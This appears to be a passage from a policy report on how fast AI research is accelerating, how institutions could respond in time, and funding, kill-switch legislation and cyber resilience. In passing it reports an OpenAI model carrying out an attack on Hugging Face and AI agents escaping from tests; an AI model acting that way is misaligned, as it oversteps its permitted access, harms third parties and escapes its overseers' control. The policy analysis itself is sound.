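Here d is the doubling time, T is the level at which AI becomes dangerous, L is its present level and R is the time an institution needs to act. The logarithm is the number of doublings from L to T.

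Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a month, or 160 working hours. This threshold is only an example, since nobody knows the right one. The length of tasks AI can complete would have to grow tenfold, or double 3.3 times, from 16 hours in May 2026, which is the longest METR can measure reliably. The table shows how much time an institution would have to spare if it began to act in May.

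| Doubling time | Months until AI reaches 160 hours | To spare if the response takes 12 months | To spare if it takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (METR's whole record) | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| 4.3 months (METR's data since 2023) | 14 | 2 | −4 |
| 2.15 months (twice as fast again) | 7 | −5 | −11 |

When the doubling time shrinks by a third, from 6.5 to 4.3 months, an institution that needs a year to respond loses three quarters of its spare time, because its response still takes a year. An institution that started in December would have seven months less spare time in every row, and at the 4.3-month pace it would be almost five months late.

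Uncertainty about the present level matters just as much. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which would take almost 16 months at one doubling every 4.3 months. The choice of measure matters even more. At that pace and 80 percent reliability, AI would take 11 months to reach 160 hours from Naam's extrapolated 26.7 hours, but about three and a half years from OpenAI's 12 minutes.

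Delays in testing also shorten the warning. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, doesn't test every model, and publishes horizons only for public ones. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the model's horizon is published at least three months after the company started using it.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 20 percent less time than the one before, the 14 months in the middle row would shrink to about 11.

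### Is AI research already speeding up?

AI could shorten the doubling time by doing more of the research. At OpenAI, agents worked fewer hours in total than the research staff until June. By mid-August they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

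In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Such figures measure activity rather than progress, so they also rise when an agent spends all night on a bad idea.

Companies have also asked their staff how much AI helps. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey behind Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated R&D because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was very low, but only because of other evidence.

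METR then studied the question from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that from August to October, METR's staff did the work of two and a half full-time employees, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

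This appears to conflict with Epoch AI's own index, which according to IFP showed no recent speed-up as of August. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. A company can also improve faster by catching up with its rivals, without the industry's best models improving any faster.

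A separate analysis by Epoch AI did find a speed-up on three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Anthropic has probably sped up on work of that kind, but the evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace is much weaker.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even a doubling at one company would be a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

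1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, the labour speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
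3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed by now may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which is close to Cotra's figure, but METR has found it hard to get accurate answers to questions about speed-ups. The second step also depends heavily on how much labour is assumed to matter relative to experiments. If labour mattered twice as much, a threefold software speed-up would require labour to speed up only about fivefold, not ninefold.

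Cotra worries that the acceleration could compound, and a naive extrapolation would then put superintelligence within a year. In Naam's data, though, OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company for which METR estimated the doubling.

### Compute and incidents

Tracking compute could give earlier warning than any test, because a company has to assign chips to a training run before the new model exists. Epoch AI publishes data on data centres and chip sales, but these don't show how a company uses its chips. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide compute between training, other research and customers. It also wants them to disclose how much compute goes to AI-designed experiments, how often people review AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The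 law requires almost none of this. Even complete figures wouldn't show progress from better algorithms.

Incident reports can show that safeguards are failing, but only after something has gone wrong. A company that monitors its models closely may also report more incidents than a careless one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models they use internally. According to IFP, however, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose its models' attack on Hugging Face.

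Bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up AI research. A deadline helps only if the company notices the problem, and OpenAI took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

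### Thresholds set in advance

Institutions can respond faster if they decide beforehand what each warning will trigger. IFP recommends "if-then" commitments, under which a company must add protections or reconsider a release if its AI reaches a certain capability or level of risk. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI, to draft these commitments with industry.

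Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

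METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but says it is plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. When the confidence interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to say the threshold has been met, and a company that decides for itself has a reason to wait. A rule could avoid this by naming an outside judge, or by taking effect once the company can no longer rule out a speed-up of 2.

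AI can also jump past a threshold between tests. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about 5 to about 12 hours. An alarm set at 10 hours would have gone off only after the model had passed that level.

The remedy is to set the alarm well below the dangerous level. If tests are I months apart, the alarm level should be the dangerous level divided by

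2^((I + R)/d)

Suppose the dangerous level is 160 hours, tests are three months apart and the response takes a year. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the alarm should go off at about 14 hours. With a doubling time of 2.15 months, it should go off at about 1.3 hours, a level that AI passed long ago. An alarm set that low would also give many false alarms, so it makes sense to tie easy measures to it, such as more frequent tests, and save more burdensome ones for higher levels. Setting the alarm this way allows for steady growth between tests, but a larger jump could still leave too little time to respond.

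### Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

Frequent testing is easier for someone already inside the company. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who has much the same access to an AI company as an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September and cited the banking industry, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. They might therefore notice a jump in capability before the company starts using the model.

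By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei had included them in his five principles for proposed legislation. The White House Accord recommends similar steps across the industry. But unlike bank supervisors, who are public officials with legal powers, an evaluator invited by the company depends on it for access and can't order it to stop anything.

METR's assessment shows another limit. METR took no payment from Anthropic and published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and described what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing them might speed up the race that evaluators are supposed to help control. But the redactions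 prevent outsiders from checking the most important claim about the pace of AI research. Showing the full evidence to a government agency would reduce this problem, and IFP accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government.

Employees may also know things that no evaluator has asked about. SB 53 protects those who report activities they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protections for reporting security flaws, legal violations or dangers to public safety. Neither would necessarily cover someone who reported only that research had become twice as fast, because a faster pace isn't illegal and the employee might not be able to show it was dangerous.

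## What should governments build in advance, and how much should they spend?

If an employee reports that research at an AI company has doubled in speed, someone in government needs to be able to check the claim and act on it. That takes experts, access to the company's models, legal authority and a plan that officials have rehearsed. A government can't assemble all of this in the weeks after a warning.

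Suppose that after a warning, Congress takes six months to pass a law, an agency takes nine months to hire experts and get them security clearances, the experts take three months to learn how the companies' systems work, and officials take one month to decide what to do. Done one after another, these steps take 19 months. If the government completes the first three steps before the warning, it can respond in one month. This preparation gains as much time as slowing AI by 18 months after the warning, without delaying any of AI's benefits.

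These durations are made up, but the real ones can be months or years. The AI Security Institute and SpecterOps needed five months to build a single simulated network. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took about three months and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, so following that one question continuously at five companies would need about a dozen people. Amodei warns that Congress can take several years to act, and he expects AI to change from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in that time.

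### What the United States has built

The US government's main AI testing body, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress gave its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $1.85 billion, so the centre's share was about half a percent.

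The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes, while others hope that closer ties to the president will bring the centre more influence and money.

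President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in early June. The order's goals include protecting government and private computer systems and reducing burdensome regulation of AI, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Under a framework that followed, companies can voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). Because the testing period depends on a release date, it doesn't suit a model that a company keeps to itself, such as the one that carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

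The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses what happens inside companies by providing for controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the current terms for companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration hasn't explained how it will check that companies comply.

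### Britain, the European Union and California

If $10 million is an eighth of the AI Security Institute's budget, Britain spends about $80 million a year on it. But the institute isn't a regulator, so it relies on companies to let it test their unreleased models.

The European Union has much stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI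 and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which would leave the Commission without authority over such tests.

California's SB 53 makes companies publish safety frameworks, but IFP points out that it requires no disclosures specifically about automated AI R&D.

The table compares what each of these could do about a dangerous model that a company hadn't released.

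| Institution or rule | Could outsiders examine the model? | Could the government stop its use? |
|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | If the company agrees | No |
| AI Security Institute | If the company agrees | No |
| European Commission | Lawyers disagree | It can restrict sales, but its power over research is in dispute |
| SB 53 | No, but the company must publish its safety framework | No |
| White House Accord | Through audits the company has agreed to | No |

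### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would fill part of this gap. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

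The department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", which means a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The attack on Hugging Face would clearly count, and many smaller mistakes might too, depending on how officials and courts interpret "risky".

A shutdown order works only if someone notices the problem in time. OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face six days after it ended, too late for a shutdown order to prevent it. An order to the developer also can't shut down copies that someone has stolen or legally downloaded. And if hospitals and banks come to depend on a model, officials will hesitate to switch it off unless those customers have practised working without it. The bill would still be useful, because a company that has never tested its shutdown procedure may find in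 an emergency that it doesn't work.

### Which preparations are worth making even if the danger never comes?

A *low-regret measure* is a policy worth having even if the feared risk never appears. IFP gives five criteria for choosing policies on automated AI R&D now, while the risk is uncertain:

1. They should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
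3. They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. They shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. They shouldn't create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

IFP makes 23 recommendations that it believes meet these criteria, including giving the US centre at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier proposed a staff of 184 at that budget, or about $457,000 per person. The America First Policy Institute recommended $50–100 million. The increase would only bring the US centre's budget up to that of Britain's.

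IFP cares more about what the centre could do than about its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior official, to post staff inside AI companies, and to organise outside testers. The centre could also pay companies for safety work, for example by subsidising the chips their alignment teams use.

This proposal does well on most of the criteria. More testing staff wouldn't slow anyone's use of AI, and the same people could study hacking and biological risks if automated AI R&D proved disappointing. Misuse is a bigger concern, because an agency that posts staff inside a company, pays the company and relies on its goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. Congress could reduce that danger by giving the centre a legal right of access, so that a company couldn't punish a critical report by shutting the testers out.

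IFP also wants the centre to write guidelines for a period of extremely rapid progress. Companies and officials would agree in advance on what level of risk is unacceptable, how closely people must supervise AI research, and how to move researchers and chips to safety work or customers without bankrupting the companies. IFP thinks the main benefit would come from the planning itself, and doesn't expect anyone to follow the guidelines exactly.

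Writing such a plan costs little more than staff time and would make a hurried, badly designed response less likely. But once the plan is in use, companies that follow voluntary guidelines will fall behind those that don't, which IFP's criterion about cautious companies is meant to prevent. The plan therefore needs a way to bind every company at once. Officials could rehearse it with a made-up report that one company's research has suddenly tripled in speed, and check whether any participant has the authority to act.

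IFP also recommends tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend America's lead and give it more time to manage the risks. These controls fit the criteria much less well. They restrict Chinese hospitals and banks as well as Chinese frontier developers, and American firms lose sales whether or not the danger appears. They also help the leading country even if it isn't the more cautious one. The case for them is serious, because a country with no lead can't slow down without being overtaken. But they are a strategic bet, and someone who thinks the risk from automated AI R&D is small could reasonably regret them.

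### How much is it worth paying to avoid a 1 percent risk?

Charles Jones approached spending the way governments decide whether to pay for safer roads. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks of dying, not the sum for which anyone would sell their life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

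Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone:

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

This is more than a year's GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, each person could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a year. That is 5.9 percent of GDP, which Jones rounds down to 5.

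For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones thinks this shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a risk of death, though he doesn't claim that it was the right amount to give up. None of these figures includes the value of future generations.

The $100,000 is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. They should pay less if the spending removes only part of it.

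### How well does the spending have to work?

Jones's 2025 paper adds this question to the calculation. Let X be total spending, measured in years of GDP. The remaining risk is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of this removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. In his main case, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5 percent.

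In this case, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

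But these results seem to leave out most of the cost. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The mismatch appears to arise because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

If we count the cost in full, the best level of spending in Jones's main case is zero, and each of his ten-year results applies to a risk ten times as high. Jones gives 8.3 percent of GDP a year as the best response to a 0.5 percent risk, but with the full cost counted, it is the best response to a 5 percent risk. Spending 15.8 percent is the best response to a 10 percent risk. Anyone who accepts AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and applies them to the coming decade, should still want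 to spend amounts this large. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent needs better evidence that the spending would work to justify it.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that calculations like Jones's assume a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking whether it would have reasons to help them. Such reasons could lower the estimated risk from AI that escapes control, but they wouldn't reduce the danger from people who misuse AI.

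*The Economics of p(doom)* also arrives at a very large figure. Even at the low end of AI experts' risk estimates, a government should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk. But the calculation compares a dangerous AI with one that is certain to be safe, so the 10 percent is the value of removing the risk entirely. It doesn't show that any available programme could do that.

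### Is $100 billion a year a sensible budget?

In January, Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk. In his February slides, he wrote that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent, or about $100 billion.

We can check whether $100 billion a year is worth spending without relying on his model. It comes to about $300 a year for each American, or $3,000 over ten years. If we value a life at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. If the original risk is 5 percent, the spending has to eliminate only 0.6 percent of that risk.

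Under the assumptions of Jones's main case, spending $100 billion a year for ten years would lower a 1 percent risk only to about 0.99 percent. That probably understates the effect of the first dollars, because governments can start with cheap measures that clearly help, but it may be realistic for the last ones. At $1 million each, $100 billion would pay for 100,000 researchers, far more than the number of experienced people available, so most of the money would have to go on things governments can buy in bulk, such as chips for safety research and better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics.

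IFP's $84 million is less than a thousandth of Jones's $100 billion, and costs each American about 25 cents a year. At $10 million a life, it would be worth spending if it saved an average of nine lives a year. So the argument for the centre's larger budget doesn't require accepting Jones's figure, or even believing that AI could kill everyone.

### Taxing chips to pay for safety

AI companies bear only a small part of the harm they might cause, so Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research.

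Suppose companies buy $400 billion of these chips a year. A 25 percent tax would raise $100 billion if they kept buying the same number. If they bought a fifth fewer, it would raise $80 billion and slow the growth of compute. The two aims conflict, since a tax high enough to stop most purchases would raise very little money.

A chip tax also does poorly on IFP's criteria. It would raise the price of chips that serve a hospital as much as chips that train a frontier model, so it would slow the spread of existing AI. Companies might also build their data centres in countries without the tax. A tax on compute used for capability research would be better targeted, but it would need the same verified records as a compute cap. Governments can already fund safety research from ordinary taxes, as they do other research.

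### Preparing for lost wages and unequal gains

If AI replaces people faster than they can find other work, governments will also have to deal with lost income. In July, sixteen Nobel laureates were among those who called for urgent preparation, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Jones expects the effect on wages to vary by job. Automating three quarters of a radiologist's tasks could raise radiologists' pay, because the rest of the work still needs a person and becomes more valuable. If AI can do the whole job, as it might for drivers, wages fall. He thinks an economy transformed by AI would eventually be rich enough to share its gains widely, though the transition might be hard.

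Amodei suggests starting with better statistics on job losses and *wage insurance*, which pays people part of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job. If someone who earned $60,000 could find only a job that pays $40,000, insurance that covered half the loss would pay $10,000 a year. This is close to a low-regret measure, because it costs little if few people lose their jobs and expands automatically if many do. He would also give employers tax incentives to avoid layoffs, accepting some inefficiency to slow job losses.

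If demand for human work falls permanently, Amodei thinks governments may need to provide a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion, or 10 percent of current GDP. In Jones's slower simulation, AI has raised income by only about 4 percent by 2040, which would cover less than half of that cost. AI's gains alone could pay for the basic income only if growth were much faster. People also have influence because institutions need their work. Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose that influence, and a basic income wouldn't restore it.

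Governments also need to prepare for the benefits of AI. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he expects AI to design more drugs than regulators can handle. Regulators could decide now what evidence they would need before accepting a computer simulation in place of some animal tests. Faster approval would save lives whether or not governments slow frontier AI, and would reduce the medical harm from a delay.

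### Could early rules do more harm than good?

People often can't predict how a technology will cause harm until it is too late to control it easily, a problem known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. Amodei used to give this as a reason for caution about regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he thought a detailed law would probably create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic instead supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures.

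He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain level of compute for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI R&D. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations licensed by the government. The government could block models that failed.

The objection to premature rules applies much less to hiring experts than to writing detailed requirements, because experts can turn to a new danger when one appears. IFP worries that if governments wait, frightened politicians would choose something crude, such as a ban on AI data centres, which would prevent many harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. Some in Congress already want to go much further than Amodei. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and others introduced a bill that would permanently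 ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Large companies could also benefit from rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 0.02 percent for one that earns $50 billion. A compute threshold exempts most small companies, but the largest companies can still influence the tests. Anthropic drafted its own proposal for the law and promised substantial money to support it. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for Congress to have its own experts to judge it.

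Officials could abuse emergency powers, just as they could abuse the power to slow companies down. Amodei would limit the power to block models to the four risks he names. Congress could also make a shutdown order expire after a few days unless a court extended it. These limits would work less well if the White House also controlled the experts who supply the evidence, so the US centre's new reporting arrangement is more troubling.

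### What would the current US government accept?

The Trump administration opposes strong regulation, largely because it fears falling behind China. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, but later that month told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Congress hasn't passed strong regulation either. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that in September some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards.

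Government expertise has more support than binding rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science official, told Congress in January that the testing centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). In June, a House committee advanced a Republican's bill to make the centre permanent in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

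The administration has instead proposed cuts to NIST for 2027 and a $707 million cut to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect computer networks and already has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, MeriTalk reported. The $707 million cut is more than eight times what IFP wants for the testing centre.

The Great American AI Act would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Companies would find one national standard simpler to follow than fifty state ones. But if the act overrode SB 53 before Congress passed equivalent duties, the country would lose some of the few rules that require companies to disclose anything, even though it would have more experts.

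## Which weak points in society can be strengthened in time?

If a hospital can restore its records from backups within an hour, an AI that can break into its computers is much less dangerous, even though the AI is just as capable. IFP calls this *AI resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. The more resilient a country is, the more capable AI can become before the country needs to slow it down.

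*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) contrasts this approach with attempts to control what developers build and who can use it. Suppose criminals want to use AI to hack a water company. Police can deter them from trying, the company can fix its software so that the attack fails, and its engineers can practise running the pumps by hand so that people still have water if the attack succeeds. The paper calls these avoidance, defence and remedy, and it calls the capacity to keep adapting "resilience". For example, a company that can find and fix new flaws every week is better prepared for attacks that nobody has thought of yet than a company that has fixed only one flaw.

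Resilience also makes a pause in AI development safer, because it reduces the state hazard from models that already exist.

### The adaptation buffer

The *adaptation buffer* is the time between when a dangerous capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments use this time to build defences. She was replying to people who want to indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading.

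Toner argues that the best AI model gets more expensive to train each year, while matching any fixed level of capability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough of it in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would still miss more and more bombs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even with uranium as scarce as it is, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.

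Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can keep new models private for months or years before anyone releases a downloadable equivalent. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so preparation starts sooner.

The buffer ends when an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run, reaches the same capability. Its developer can't monitor or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. That July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months for two earlier models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so these figures don't show whether the gap is still shrinking.

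Open-weight models can also be very cheap. At list prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost the institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

Open-weight models might take longer to match Claude Mythos Preview's April jump. The US testing centre found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking (CAISI). IFP still expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already urged organisations in June to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*,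 Uren (2026) takes their warning to mean that nobody can still limit such capabilities to well-meaning users.

### Is six months long enough to repair known flaws?

Every year, the telecommunications company Verizon studies how quickly organisations repair their software. In its 2026 report, the median time to fix a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. That looks comfortably shorter than a buffer of six and a half months, or about 195 days. If organisations fixed half of their remaining flaws every 43 days, the share left at the end would be

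0.5^(195/43) ≈ 0.04

or 4 percent.

But the same report found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the most urgent flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent. These flaws were on a US government list of those attackers were already using. Evidently some organisations repair their systems in weeks, while others leave a few machines unrepaired for a very long time. The median gives little indication of how slow the slowest repairs are, which matters because an attacker needs only one way in.

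Carelessness is only part of the reason. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that IT staff often have to test a fix to make sure it won't crash their systems, and that many fixes require shutting a system down for a while. Workloads are also growing. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi writes for Qualys, the security firm that supplied more than a billion repair records for the study. The data predate the surge in flaws found by AI, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*.

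Installing a fix is also only the last step. Suppose defenders take a month to get access to a new model, two months to find and confirm flaws with it, two months to write the fixes and 43 days to install them. They finish after almost six and a half months, just as the open-weight models catch up, so a delay at any step would make them late.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic tried to use the buffer in this way through Project Glasswing. In April, it gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. In June, it added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

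The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July by Anthropic's count, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In October, the company widened a separate programme that lets vetted security teams use its models with weaker safeguards. That was six months after Glasswing launched, about the length of the whole buffer.

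Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. Much of the world's software depends on open-source code, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The table shows how many flaws Anthropic had reported to the maintainers and how many it knew they had fixed. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

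| Date | Flaws reported | Flaws fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers fixed about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. They may get faster, and Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about. But Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once a maintainer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

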